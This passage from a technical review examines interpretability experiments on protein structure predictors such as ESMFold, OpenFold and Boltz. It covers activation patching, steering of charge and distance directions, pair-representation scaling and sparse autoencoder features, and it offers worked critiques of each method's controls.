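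Lu and colleagues suggest that the standard patch needs enough remaining blocks to spread, because the region's new shape conflicts with its old distances to the rest of the chain and the network needs those blocks to reconcile the two.

This conflict can be a triangle violation. Suppose residues 50 and 67, at the two ends of the region, are 12 Å apart in the target, and residue 48 is 5.5 Å from residue 50 and 15 Å from residue 67. The patch changes the distance between 50 and 67 to 5.5 Å but leaves the others alone. The path from 48 to 67 through 50 is now only 11 Å, so the stored distance of 15 Å between 48 and 67 is 4 Å longer than the triangle inequality allows.

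The success of earlier standard patches suggests that later blocks can resolve such conflicts, as the designers of triangle updates intended. But the researchers measured the final structure, not the distances in the pair vectors, and the structure module may have resolved some of the conflicts. Their pathway tests disabled seq2pair and pair2seq but left the triangle updates on. A direct test would be to patch a hairpin at block 30, disable the triangle updates in the following blocks, and check whether the region's distances to its surroundings still adjust.

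Patching whole vectors also makes it hard to tell which information matters, because a late pair vector carries distance, charge and strand orientation together, and a patch replaces all of them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists this problem among the main risks of patching, along with unnatural internal states and narrow datasets.

### How residue information enters the pair vectors

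Single-representation patches could stop working after block 7 because the pair representation has by then received what it needs. To test this, Lu and colleagues measured how far the target's pair vectors move towards the donor's after a patch:

α = ⟨z_patched − z_target, z_donor − z_target⟩ / ‖z_donor − z_target‖²

The *interpolation coefficient* α is 0 if the patched run still matches the target and 1 if it matches the donor. In 400 cases where patching the single representation at block 0 had produced a hairpin, almost all of the rise in α occurred within the first ten blocks, and α changed only gradually afterwards.

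They then blocked seq2pair in blocks 0 to 10. The rapid rise disappeared, and the pair vectors never came to resemble the donor's, even though seq2pair worked normally in the remaining 37 blocks. The same happened in OpenFold and Boltz-1, though in Boltz-1 the relevant steps are in the alignment module.

Some loss was inevitable in ESMFold, because seq2pair is the only route from the single representation to the pair representation. The failure to recover later is more informative. The later blocks may be less able to write this information, or the residue vectors may have drifted back towards the target by then.

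The coefficient α measures movement only along the line between target and donor. If the target were at (0, 0), the donor at (4, 0) and the patched vector at (2, 3), α would be 0.5 even though the patched vector would be 3.6 units from both. A value near 1 therefore doesn't show that the patched run closely matches the donor.

When the researchers patched the pair representation itself at block 0, α quickly fell back towards 0. They interpret this as the network overwriting the patch, but α could also fall if the patch survived intact. ESMFold's pair vectors initially encode only sequence separation, which is the same for matching pairs in the two regions, so after one block the donor and target differ very little. If later blocks added differences nine times as large in unrelated directions, an intact patch would give an α of only 1/82.

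Disabling seq2pair for 15 blocks at a time gives more direct evidence for the early window. After a single-representation patch at block 0, hairpin formation fell sharply when the disabled stretch began in the first blocks. It recovered fully when the stretch began after block 12 in ESMFold and OpenFold, or after block 4 in Boltz-1. Disabling pair2seq over the same stretches had little effect, so the loss isn't just a general consequence of removing a pathway.

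### Steering charge

Lu and colleagues tested whether the network uses charge by changing it in the single representation, along the direction that separates positive from negative residues. They added this direction to the residues of one helix and subtracted it from those of the other:

sᵢ′ = sᵢ + 3σv on the first helix, and sᵢ′ = sᵢ − 3σv on the second

Here v is the charge direction, scaled to length 1, and σ is the standard deviation of the residues' positions along v. Opposite charges on facing strands help stabilise natural hairpins, so the edit should favour a hairpin.

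Across about 500 loops in the helical targets, steering increased the share of residue pairs between the two sides that formed a backbone hydrogen bond, defined as a nitrogen and an oxygen less than 3.5 Å apart. The effect was largest when a 15-block steering window began in blocks 0 to 5, which matches the early stage. Steering in later blocks had a smaller effect.

Hydrogen bonds can also appear when a protein collapses into a ball, so the researchers excluded cases in which the radius of gyration, a measure of how spread out the protein is, fell below 0.7 times its normal value. This removes the worst cases, but a protein that shrinks to 0.75 times its normal radius still passes, even though it has lost more than half its volume (0.75³ ≈ 0.42). On their project page, Lu and colleagues show a protein collapsing as the steering gets stronger, and suggest that the vectors may have moved outside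 the range the network can handle.

In a control on 500 existing hairpins, giving both strands the same charge moved them apart, by about 10 Å on average with early steering. In helical targets, giving the two helices opposite charges brought them closer together. Both tests use the same direction, so these effects are less likely to come from general disruption caused by adding a vector.

The comparison would be stronger if it used the same proteins for both tests. The strands of a hairpin start almost as close together as they can be, so nearly any disruption moves them apart. An increase of 10 Å means the hairpin is no longer intact. Testing all four combinations of charge on both groups would separate the effect of charge from that of the starting structure.

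The charge direction might also capture more than charge, because the positive and negative residue types differ in size as well.

### Steering distance

The late-stage test uses the weights of the linear distance probe. For every pair of residues that would face each other in a hairpin, the researchers moved both zᵢⱼ and zⱼᵢ in the direction that lowers the decoded distance:

zᵢⱼ′ = zᵢⱼ − 20σŵ

Here ŵ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, and σ is the standard deviation of the pair vectors along it. The intended distance was 5.5 Å, as in a natural hairpin.

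Steering ten blocks at a time worked best in blocks 20 to 35, where about 40% of the facing pairs formed hydrogen bonds. That is close to the maximum if the count covers only opposite residues, because only every second opposite pair in an antiparallel pairing bonds directly. Distance steering also induced hairpins in OpenFold and Boltz-1.

However, a step of 20 standard deviations is far larger than the probe implies is necessary. With an R² of 0.9 and true distances that have a standard deviation of 10 Å, the decoded distances have a standard deviation of about 9.5 Å, so moving a pair from 12 Å to 5.5 Å should take about 0.7 standard deviations. A step of 20 would lower the decoded distance by 190 Å, to an impossible −178 Å. If all 128 directions varied equally, the added vector would also be almost twice as long as a typical deviation from the average pair vector.

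The experiment therefore shows that pushing strongly in this direction brings residues together, but not that the network treats position along it as a calibrated distance. A better test would use steps of one or two standard deviations and check whether the change in the structure matches the change in the decoded distance. If small steps had no effect, the network might encode the distances it uses along other directions that correlate with the probe's.

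Smaller edits can change predicted distances too. Liu and colleagues removed individual features, found with a sparse dictionary, from ESMFold's pair vectors while recycling ran as normal. At the affected pairs, the distogram changed 1.81 times as much as after a matched control edit.

Steering in the single representation shows why the choice of array matters. Jedryszek and colleagues added secondary-structure directions to Boltz-1's single representation at the end of the trunk and compared the results with those from random directions of the same size. The helix direction raised the share of helical residues by 0.039, or about four residues in a 100-residue protein, and the coil direction raised the share of coil by 0.061. The strand direction changed the share of strand by −0.001, although it identified strand residues with an F1 of 0.78 on the same proteins.

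Adding a strand direction to the single representation also failed at all 13 Pairformer layers they tried. They suggest that strand pairing depends on the pair representation, which edits to the single representation can't change inside the Pairformer. This fits with distance steering having worked on the pair vectors. Another possible reason for the failure is that a strand direction added to single residues cannot specify which residues should pair.

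Removing the helix or coil direction hardly changed the predicted structure, with shifts of at most 0.004. But in a related test, more flexible classifiers could still recover secondary structure after the removal. Boltz-1 may therefore have used a remaining copy of the information, so the result doesn't show that the model can predict the structure without it.

### Scaling the pair representation

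Lu and colleagues also multiplied ESMFold's entire pair representation by factors from 0 to 2 just before the structure module. Across 600 proteins, the predicted structures expanded as the factor increased. Scaling the single representation had almost no effect. They conclude that the structure module uses the pair representation as a distance map.

The size changes steadily, but scaling a distance map in the probe's format wouldn't change every distance by the same factor. If the decoded distance is w · z + b, multiplying z by c changes a distance d to c(d − b) + b. With b = 15 Å and c = 1.5, pairs closer than 15 Å would move closer together (10 Å becomes 7.5 Å), and pairs farther apart would move farther apart (30 Å becomes 37.5 Å). Neighbouring residues also have to stay 3.8 Å apart unless the chain breaks, so a real protein can grow only by unfolding. Plotting the change separately for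 short and long distances would be more informative than the mean.

Normalisation complicates the comparison between the single and pair representations. AlphaFold2's structure module, whose design ESMFold reuses, normalises both on entry, which largely cancels any change of scale. The null result for the single representation may therefore be due to normalisation rather than a lack of useful information. In Meta's code, a linear map with a constant offset comes before the normalisation, so scaling can still have an effect by changing the offset's relative size.

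Suzuki and Amagasa (2026), in *Biasing Conformational Sampling in AlphaFold 3 and Boltz‑2 via Pair Representation Scaling*, multiplied the pair representation by a single number before the Pairformer. In tests on 86 proteins with two known structures each, the predictions became more varied and included alternative structures that the networks normally missed, especially in AlphaFold 3. The predicted distance distributions also shifted, so the change occurs before the diffusion module produces coordinates.

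Scaling may work by changing the balance between old and new information. Each update normalises the pair vector before using it, so doubling the vector hardly changes the first update. But the block adds that update to a vector twice as long, which halves the update's relative weight. Smaller scaling factors give the Pairformer's updates more influence.

Lee, Kalicki and colleagues (2026), in *ConforNets*, replaced the single factor with a learned linear map:

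zᵢⱼ′ = Wzᵢⱼ + b

One study applied the same affine map, with a 128 × 128 matrix W and offset b, to every pair in OpenFold3 during the last recycle. Applying the map just before the Pairformer gave more control over the predicted structure than applying it at the other places tested. On 104 proteins with two known structures, training two such maps to produce different predictions found the alternative structures more often than existing methods did.

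With 16,512 adjustable numbers, a map trained on one protein could exploit peculiarities of that protein. The transfer tests are more convincing. Lee and colleagues trained a map to produce a particular structure of one protein, then applied it unchanged to that protein's relatives:

| Protein family | Desired state | Without the map | With the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-protein-coupled receptors | Active | 24% | 79% |
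| Kinases | DFG-out | 6% | 23% |
| Transporters | Open to the outside | 16% | 57% |

The map treats every pair alike, so it can't contain a list of which residues should move. It must change a property that the pair vectors of related proteins encode in a similar way. This property may not be distance, because the vectors are taken from before the Pairformer and also carry evolutionary and chemical information.

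### Exchanging representations between networks

If separate networks organise their representations in the same way, a patch from one might work in another. Lu and colleagues tested this for ESMFold, OpenFold and Boltz-1. They *whitened* the vectors, which removes the mean and gives every direction the same variance. They then found the rotation that best matched one network's vectors to another's. The aligned vectors agreed with an R² of roughly 0.75 to 0.9. Patching success ranged from 10% to 22%.

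A rotation can turn the space but not create new features, so the agreement is impressive. Some agreement is expected, however, because all three networks train with a distogram loss and often predict the same structure. The patching results are more informative than the R² because they show that the second network can use some of what it receives. Comparing proteins for which the networks predict different structures would show whether the alignment reflects more than a shared prediction.

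*Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (Jang, Kim and Ahn, 2026) compared the pair representations of four newer networks: AlphaFold3, Protenix, ESMFold2 and OpenDDE. The representations matched well when the networks predicted similar structures and less well when the predictions differed. This suggests that the representations share information about the predicted structure, not just the input.

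They then trained a small neural network to convert each pair vector from one network's format to another's, averaged the converted vectors with the receiving network's own, and passed the result to that network's diffusion module. The share of acceptable antibody–antigen interfaces rose from 48% to 62% for Protenix, from 52% to 63% for ESMFold2 and from 59% to 68% for OpenDDE. The gains for other protein–protein interfaces were only 2 to 4 percentage points.

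The diffusion modules can therefore use geometric information from another network's pair vectors. But averaging is a less demanding test than replacement, because the receiving network's own vectors can supply information that the conversion loses. The conversion is also nonlinear, so it can work even if the networks don't share a linear format.

### Patching between ligand-free and ligand-bound forms

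A protein often changes shape when it binds a ligand, a smaller molecule such as a drug. Biochemists call the form without the ligand *apo* and the form with it *holo*. *How Do Co-folding Models Organize Structural Information?* uses patching between the two forms to find where Boltz-1 computes this change.

The trunk doesn't fully resolve the changes in the protein's backbone before the diffusion module begins. The pair vectors within the protein and those linking it to the ligand still impose partly inconsistent constraints, which the diffusion module reconciles. For example, the protein's internal distances might describe a closed pocket while its distances to the ligand require an open one.

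This counts against the idea that triangle updates enforce consistency. Boltz-1's Pairformer has 48 blocks with these updates, and many triangles include both pairs within a chain and pairs between molecules. But a patch that combines vectors from the apo and holo runs would itself create some of the conflict. Counting violations in unpatched holo runs would show how much arises without patching.

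### Readable by block 18, effective from block 25

Khire and colleagues could decode most distances in OpenFold by block 18, with an R² of 0.83, but patching the pair representation works best around blocks 30 to 40. It seems strange that replacing the distances has so little effect around block 18 if the pair representation already contains them.

The most likely reason is that later blocks overwrite the patch. A pair patch leaves the alignment unchanged, and the alignment keeps adding information about the target in every block. The results from Boltz-1 support this, because its Pairformer has no such source of information and pair patches work almost anywhere in it. Distance steering in ESMFold is also consistent with this explanation. It worked from about block 20, somewhat earlier than single-block patches, and it repeated the push over ten blocks, which would make it harder to overwrite.

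The two measurements also concern different distances. R² depends mostly on pairs far apart, while a hairpin depends on pairs about 5 Å apart. In OpenFold, errors for pairs under 10 Å mostly grew between blocks 20 and 30, then shrank. Late patches may work better because the hairpin's distances are more precise by then.

The distances at block 18 may also be mostly a by-product, and later blocks may build the distances the network uses. Patching at block 18 and then blocking all later writes from the alignment would help test this. If the hairpin formed, the distances at block 18 would be sufficient, and overwriting would explain the delay. If it did not, either the later writes are necessary for any hairpin or the readable distances at block 18 are not the ones the network uses. Running the donor itself with the same writes blocked would distinguish these two cases.

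## Sparse dictionaries trained on the ESMFold folding trunk

A patch replaces everything in a pair vector, and a probe can find only properties the researcher chose in advance. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions, called *features*, without a list of properties to look for, and represents each vector as a sum of a few of them. Researchers first used SAEs on ESMFold's language model. Liu and colleagues then trained them on both representations in the trunk, labelled the features and traced their effects from block to block.

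### How a dictionary describes a vector

An SAE has an encoder, which gives every feature a score, and a decoder, which rebuilds the vector from the features with the highest scores. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes the version that Liu and colleagues use:

z = TopK(W_enc (x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Here x is the original vector, b is a learned offset, and each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The result, z, is the vector's *code*. Training adjusts both matrices and b to minimize the squared difference between x and x̂.

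For example, take the vector x = (5, 1, 1), a dictionary of four features, k = 2 and no offset. Each score in this example is the dot product of x with the feature's direction:

| Feature | Direction | Score | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The decoder returns 5 × (1, 0, 0) + 1.4 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (5, 0.84, 1.12), which is 0.2 away from the original. Using features 1 and 2 instead would leave an error of 1. If the last two numbers often rise together in the data, feature 4 is worth having even though features 2 and 3 together could represent the same values.

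Earlier SAEs kept their codes sparse by penalising the sum of the coefficients, which also shrinks the coefficients that remain. TopK avoids this and lets the researcher set the number of active features directly.

The usual measure of reconstruction is *explained variance*, which is R² applied to whole vectors. Even at a value of 0.90, the typical error is about 32% (√0.10) of the vector's typical deviation from the average.

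### Dictionaries on ESMFold's language model

Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries on layers 18 and 36 of the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2, using data from 10 million protein sequences. Besides TopK SAEs, they used *Matryoshka* SAEs, which divide the dictionary into nested groups that must each reconstruct the vector on their own. The smallest group has to capture broad properties, and the larger ones can add detail.

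To test whether the codes keep what ESMFold needs, they replaced the last layer's vectors with reconstructions and let ESMFold predict the structure. They also removed the other layers, so that the trunk could not get the missing information from them. These are the average backbone errors (RMSD) against experimental structures:

| What the trunk receives from ESM-2 | Error |
|---|---|
| All layers | 3.1 ± 2.5 Å |
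| Nothing | 15.1 ± 5.9 Å |
| Last layer only | 2.9 ± 2.1 Å |
| Last layer, reconstructed from the code | 3.2 ± 2.6 Å |

The last layer is evidently enough, as its weight of 0.90 in ESMFold's average would suggest. The codes preserve accuracy well, and even 8 to 32 active features per residue gave reasonable structures, compared with 2,560 numbers in the original vector. (The choice of which features are active also carries information, so the compression is less extreme than it looks.)

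The test set was small and fairly easy. Parsan and colleagues used 17 of the 34 CASP14 targets, leaving out proteins of more than 700 residues and those that ESMFold predicted with an error above 10 Å. Two sets of predictions can also have the same average error but contain different structures. The structures predicted from the original and reconstructed vectors differed from each other by 3.1 ± 4.4 Å, and the spread is larger than the mean, which suggests that a few proteins changed a lot.

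They also compared individual features with 476 kinds of annotation in SwissProt. For 233 of these (49%), at least one feature matched the annotation with an F1 above 0.5. Dictionaries trained on an 8-million-parameter version of ESM-2 had matching features for only 72 to 95. In another test, on 50 proteins, they estimated contacts from how changing one residue affected ESM-2's predictions elsewhere in the sequence. The estimates were about as accurate with reconstructed vectors as with the originals.

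Finally, they steered a feature that correlates with hydrophobicity, the tendency to avoid water. Turning the feature down in myoglobin, an oxygen-storing protein, increased the surface area exposed to water by 31.5% and moved the backbone by 2.76 Å. The structure changed in the expected direction even when ESMFold received the correct amino acids.

The controls for this experiment leave some doubt. At the strongest setting, pushing the feature up exposed 16% more surface, which it should not do, so large steps may open up the protein in either direction. Three of four randomly chosen features changed the surface area by 0.00%, even with large steps. Any change to the vectors entering the trunk would normally move the atoms at least slightly, so these controls probably measured only the effect of changes in the amino acids that ESM-2 predicts. If so, they don't test the more interesting result,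 in which the sequence stayed fixed.

These dictionaries describe the trunk's input, and Parsan and colleagues left the rest of ESMFold to later work. The newer dictionaries for ESMC, the language model behind ESMFold2, have the same scope. According to Biohub's *ESMC SAE Overview*, they reconstruct one vector per residue.

### Ten dictionaries for the trunk

Liu and colleagues trained dictionaries on the single and pair representations at blocks 0, 12, 24, 36 and 47 of the trunk. The dictionaries for the single representation have 8,192 features, eight for each number in the vector. Those for the pair representation have 4,096, or 32 for each number. Every code has 16 active features.

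The pair representation supplied only 4.8 million training vectors, from 967 proteins, compared with 95 million from the single representation. That is about 5,000 pairs per protein, and pairs from the same protein resemble one another. A structural motif found in one protein in 500 would occur in about two of the 967, too few for a dictionary to learn it reliably.

For the single representation, Liu and colleagues also tried codes with more active features. Explained variance rose at every block:

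| Block | 16 active | 32 active | 64 active | 128 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.872 | 0.920 | 0.962 | 0.988 |
| 12 | 0.900 | 0.934 | 0.963 | 0.984 |
| 24 | 0.893 | 0.928 | 0.959 | 0.981 |
| 36 | 0.863 | 0.908 | 0.945 | 0.973 |
| 47 | 0.893 | 0.929 | 0.957 | 0.977 |

They chose 16 because sparser codes are easier to interpret. However, a property that matters for folding could be in the unexplained variance if that property varies little.

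They don't report explained variance for the pair dictionaries. It may well be higher than for the 1,024-dimensional vectors, because 16 directions cover a larger share of a 128-dimensional space. A linear probe predicts distance slightly better from the code than from the original pair vector, so the codes keep the geometry that probes can find. Running the rest of ESMFold on reconstructed pair vectors, as Parsan and colleagues did with ESM-2's vectors, would be a stricter test of what the codes lose.

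The dictionaries for the two representations also differ in the number of recycles used, which was one for the single representation and three for the pair representation. This difference hardly matters for the single representation. Its vectors after one and three recycles had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9997 at the blocks tested, and their sets of active features overlapped by 87 to 98%. An overlap of 88% means that 15 of the 16 features are the same.

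Liu and colleagues justify using only five blocks by showing that the single representation changes little between neighbouring blocks in the middle of the trunk. This spacing is less suitable for studying how residue information enters the pair representation, because Lu and colleagues found that this happens mostly in the first ten blocks, and there is no dictionary between blocks 0 and 12.

### Labelling the features

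A language model labelled 8,567 (14%) of the 61,440 features in the ten dictionaries. Of the labelled features, 5,595 came from the single representation and 2,972 from the pair representation. The others were presumably inactive or too rarely active to label. Elana Simon and James Zou's *InterPLM* (2024) introduced this method for protein language models.

For each feature in the single representation, the language model received the ten residues that activated the feature most strongly, each from a different protein. It was given each residue's amino acid, secondary structure, exposure and number of contacts. For each pair feature, it received summary statistics and five example pairs. For both kinds of feature, it then wrote a label of two to five words and chose a category.

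The geometric shares given earlier, 91% for pair features and 57% for single features, come from these categories. They exclude the ambiguous categories, which make up 37% of the labelled single features and 12% of the pair features. The contrast between the representations remained when Liu and colleagues swapped the questions, but the percentage for the single representation depends heavily on the question and fell even though the new question was about spatial relations.

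Liu and colleagues also checked the labels against quantities that weren't in the language model's prompt. They calculated each feature's *purity*, the share of its activations that fall on its most common amino acid. Purity averaged 0.85 for features the language model had labelled as detecting an amino acid and 0.45 for those it had labelled structural, and it separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.85. The share of a feature's top residues with a functional annotation predicted whether its label named a functional site, with an AUROC of 0.89.

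These checks are less independent than they seem. The prompt left out purity but showed the amino acid in all ten examples, so the language model could estimate purity by counting. The result shows that the labels summarise the examples sensibly and ten examples represent a feature's wider behaviour fairly well.

The most informative check concerns the pair features. Liu and colleagues grouped these by label and trained probes on one group at a time to recognise either paired strands or contacts between residues four places apart in a helix. These are the AUROC scores at block 24:

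| Features given to the probe | Strand pairing | Helix contact |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as strand | 0.938 | 0.839 |
| Labelled as helix | 0.737 | 0.989 |
| Labelled as general contact | 0.829 | 0.943 |
| Random group of the same size | 0.675 | 0.665 |
| Whole dictionary | 0.965 | 0.992 |

Each group does best on the relation that its label names, and this also holds at block 47. The labels therefore distinguish between kinds of geometry, at least for these two common structures. Some of this success was to be expected, because the prompt included the secondary structure of the pairs that activated each feature most.

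The strand features also predict helix contacts far better than a random group does. They could do this by elimination, since an active strand feature is good evidence that a pair is not in a helix. Some features may instead respond to closeness in general, since both relations involve residues that are close together.

### Tracing features from block to block

Labels describe when a feature is active but not what it does, which can be misleading. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) removed single features from language models and compared the effects with two kinds of prediction. Predictions from gradients, which measure how the output responds to a small change in the feature, had the correct sign in 91 to 97% of cases. Predictions from probes, which use only correlations, did so in 17 to 35%.

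Liu and colleagues use a gradient method called *integrated gradients* to estimate how much each feature at one block contributes to each feature at the next sampled block. They multiply the upstream code by a number α, decode it, and put the result into the trunk in place of the original vectors. ESMFold then runs to the later block, where they encode the vectors again. The contribution of upstream feature i to downstream feature j is

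IGᵢ = zᵢ ∫₀¹ ∂Fⱼ(αz)/∂zᵢ dα

where Fⱼ is the value of the downstream feature. The integral averages the gradient as the upstream code grows from zero to its real value.

The averaging matters when features interact. Suppose a downstream feature equals the product of two upstream features with values 2 and 3. Multiplying each value by its gradient at the end point gives a contribution of 6 for each, for a total of 12, twice the downstream value. Integrated gradients give 3 for each, which sum to the correct value of 6.

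TopK causes a different problem because a feature can jump from zero to a large value when it enters the top 16. Suppose a downstream feature's score is 3α, and the lowest score in the top 16 is always 2. The feature stays at zero until α reaches 2/3, then jumps to 2 and rises to 3. The gradient is 0 before the jump and 3 after it, so the integral is 3 × 1/3 = 1. The method accounts for only a third of the feature's final value because the integral leaves out the jump.

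Jumps like this are common in language models. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) zeroed one feature at a time and found that the set of active features at the next layer changed in 74 to 89% of cases. Features that entered or left the set accounted for most of the change in the code. Allowing for these changes also made integrated gradients more accurate. Liu and colleagues trace features across about 12 blocks at a time, so such jumps have more chances to occur than across the single layer in Li's experiments. The contributions they report are therefore best used to choose which features to test.

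In the resulting map, about a third of the contributions to pair features come from the single representation, and the rest come from earlier pair features. Pair features supply only about 6% of the contributions to the single representation. This asymmetry is consistent with the narrowness of pair2seq and with the patching experiments, in which disabling pair2seq had little effect on hairpins.

The agreement between the map and the patching experiments is useful because the map covers many features during ESMFold's normal operation, while the experiments concern one motif. However, if Lu and colleagues are right about the early window, the single representation's share should be much larger between blocks 0 and 12 than later. Reporting the share separately for each stretch of the trunk would allow a direct comparison.

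### Removing features in a live run

Liu and colleagues tested some of the estimated connections by removing an upstream feature during an ordinary ESMFold run and measuring the change in the downstream feature. They compared this change with the effects of other edits to the same vectors.

The choice of control strongly affects how effective a removal looks, because every block adds its updates to the existing vector. Whatever a researcher removes at block 24 is also missing from the sum at block 36, even if the blocks in between do nothing with it. Suppose the removed part has a length of 5 and a cosine of 0.4 with the direction that the downstream encoder reads. The downstream score then falls by 2 through this direct route alone. A random edit of the same length in 1,024 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.03 and changes the score by about 0.16. The removal would therefore look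 about 13 times as effective as the control even if the blocks in between computed nothing from the removed part.

The stricter control therefore matches both the length of the edit and its cosine with the downstream direction:

| | Single representation | Pair representation |
|---|---|---|
| Cases tested | 1,063 | 1,129 |
| Effect compared with an edit of equal length | 56.6 times | 31.7 times |
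| Effect compared with the stricter control | 1.42 times | 1.64 times |
| Cases in which the effect exceeds the stricter control | 62% | 88% |
| Change in the distogram compared with the control | 3.70 times | 1.81 times |

Most of the apparent effect disappears with the stricter control. A modest but real effect remains, with 95% confidence intervals of 1.38 to 1.47 for the single representation and 1.58 to 1.70 for the pair representation. The excess should come mainly from the blocks between the two features, since the direct route is the same for both edits.

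In the single representation, the control had at least as large an effect as the real connection in 38% of cases, so many individual connections in the map may be wrong or very weak, even though the average effect is clear. The results are more reliable in the pair representation, where the real connection had a larger effect than the control in 88% of cases.

The distogram changed more, so removing these features also affects predicted distances. But no single feature seems to control the structure, because the predicted fold stayed much the same whichever one Liu and colleagues removed. In the single representation, the removed part averaged only 5.4% of the vector's length, so a small effect is unsurprising. Removing a group of features with the same label would show whether they matter together.

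### Checking connections against biochemistry

Liu and colleagues report that about 73% of the estimated connections fit known biochemistry. The share is 79% for connections within either representation, 75% for those from the single to the pair representation, and 63% for those from the pair to the single.

These judgements came from a fixed set of keyword rules. For example, the rules accept a connection from a leucine feature to a feature for long-range contacts, because leucine tends to be buried in the protein's core, where distant parts of the chain meet. They reject a connection from a feature for glycine and histidine to a feature for disulfide bonds, which only cysteines can form.

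The matching rules are generous enough that some of the 73% would pass by chance. Long-range contacts count as a match for eight of the 20 amino acids, including lysine, which is usually on the surface. A feature in the "contact" category matches all four classes of pair geometry, so any connection between it and a classified pair feature passes. Pairing the same features at random would show how many connections pass by chance, but Liu and colleagues report no such baseline.

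The high share within each representation has another simple explanation. If a feature for paired strands at block 24 persists in the vector until block 36, the method will connect it to the matching feature there. The connection will satisfy the rules, although it may show only that the information stayed where it was.

Stronger connections also satisfy the rules less often. Weighted by estimated contribution, only 66% of single-to-pair connections and 46% of pair-to-single connections satisfy them. If satisfying the rules were a good sign of a real mechanism, the strongest connections should satisfy them most often.

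Some of the rejections are probably mistakes. Liu and colleagues point out that the rules reject every connection between a turn and a long-range contact because they list no relation between the two. But a turn can bring two distant parts of the chain together. A trained network may also use statistical regularities that no biochemist has described, and a plausible connection can be false. The live removals are much better evidence of what ESMFold does, despite their smaller numbers.

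### Predicting confidence and accuracy

Liu and colleagues also used the residue codes to predict how well ESMFold folds each part of a protein. With 70,859 residues from 452 proteins, they trained linear probes to predict ESMFold's own confidence (pLDDT) and its true accuracy (lDDT against the reference structure):

| Block | R² for confidence | R² for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
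| 24 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| 47 | 0.84 | 0.60 |

At block 24, the size of the vectors alone gave an R² of only 0.17 for confidence and 0.08 for accuracy.

The score for confidence at the last block is expected, because ESMFold calculates pLDDT from residue vectors that the structure module derives from this representation. The code may also contain some information about errors that pLDDT misses. It explains 0.60 of the variation in accuracy, while pLDDT alone would explain about 0.72² ≈ 0.52 if its ordinary correlation with accuracy is similar to its rank correlation of 0.72.

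Much of this could come from simple properties of residues. Features for the buried core and buried strands are associated with high accuracy, and those for exposed, flexible and terminal residues with low accuracy. These patterns are familiar in structure prediction, so burial and secondary structure would be a better baseline than the size of the vectors. The recycled single representation at block 0 already reflects a complete earlier pass, so the good score there doesn't show that ESMFold can estimate a fold's accuracy before computing the fold.

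The same codes can help annotate proteins, although simpler methods are often as good. On a panel of 139 proteins linked to brain diseases, the codes located active sites with an AUROC of 0.899 where ESMFold was confident. An InterPLM dictionary scored 0.650, but evolutionary conservation, a standard measure that needs no neural network, scored 0.927. For predicting which mutations cause disease, the change in the code scored about 0.75, while ESM-2's sequence probabilities alone scored 0.887.

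### What the code adds to the raw pair vector

Distance is only slightly easier to read from the pair code than from the original vector (an R² of 0.69 against 0.67), so the dictionary's main advantage is that people can inspect its features one at a time. The features come with labels such as "long-range proximity at about 10 Å" and with the pairs that activate them, while a linear distance probe gives one direction in 128 dimensions.

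Such labels may also explain why the code does slightly better. If different features respond to different ranges of distance, the code roughly sorts distances into bins, and a linear probe can assign each bin its own value. A probe on the original vector would have to be nonlinear to do the same.

Features can be interpretable without being the units the network computes with. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries on language models while keeping the feature directions close to their random starting values. On average, these dictionaries scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. Their scores were also close on probing (0.69 versus 0.72) and targeted editing (0.73 versus 0.72). TopK dictionaries showed the same pattern.

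Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from known features. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered only 43% of all the features, mostly the common ones, even though it explained 71% of the variance. The pair dictionaries may have the same bias, especially since they were trained on so few proteins.

Liu and colleagues compared their labelled groups with random groups, but drew all the features from trained dictionaries. A dictionary with nearly random directions would be a stricter comparison. If its features could also be divided into a strand group and a helix group that each did best on its own relation, the published result would reflect the geometry in the pair vectors rather than anything special about the learned features.

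### Triangle updates in the feature map

Connections from pair features to later pair features account for 65% of the total contribution in the map. The map doesn't show how much of this share comes from triangle updates, though they are an obvious candidate. The 12 blocks between two dictionaries contain 48 triangle operations, but a pair feature can also persist unchanged across those blocks, pass through the feed-forward network, or affect other pairs through the single representation.

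The map also combines contributions from different positions, so a connection between two contact features could mean either that a contact at (i, j) stays there or that a contact at (i, k) helps establish one at (i, j). Only the second case requires moving information between pairs, as triangle updates do.

The live removals could separate these cases. A researcher could remove a close-contact feature from one pair, (i, k), and measure the features of each other pair (i, j) where j is near k. Repeating this with the triangle updates between the two blocks disabled would show how much of the change depends on them. If the updates make distances consistent, removing the contact should shift the neighbouring distances in a direction that fits the triangle inequality. A shift in any other direction would suggest that the updates carry information between pairs without making their distances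 consistent.

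## Sparse dictionaries for AlphaFold3-style networks

The pair dictionaries for ESMFold assign a separate code to every ordered pair of residues, so the number of codes grows with the square of the protein's length. A protein of 100 residues has 10,000 pair codes. In AlphaFold3-style networks, the units are tokens, usually residues in a protein or atoms in a small molecule, and a complex of 512 tokens has 262,144 pair codes. Using one code per token would reduce these numbers to 100 and 512, but it may miss relations between tokens.

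The dictionaries for the Boltz-1 and Boltz-2 trunks use one code per token. Those for Boltz-1 omit the pair representation, while PairSAE, the dictionary for Boltz-2, is designed to encode it in the token codes.

### How PairSAE compresses the pair representation

Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *PairSAE*, train one dictionary to reconstruct both of Boltz-2's representations. (Migliorini and colleagues presented a shorter version at a workshop in 2025.) The method has four steps:

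1. Write the pair representation as a table with one row per token, where row i contains the vectors zᵢ₁, zᵢ₂ and so on, end to end. A *singular value decomposition* finds the patterns that best account for the rows and gives each token one coordinate per pattern. Keep the coordinates for the 64 strongest patterns, then repeat this for the columns. Token i now has a summary, mᵢ, of 128 numbers.
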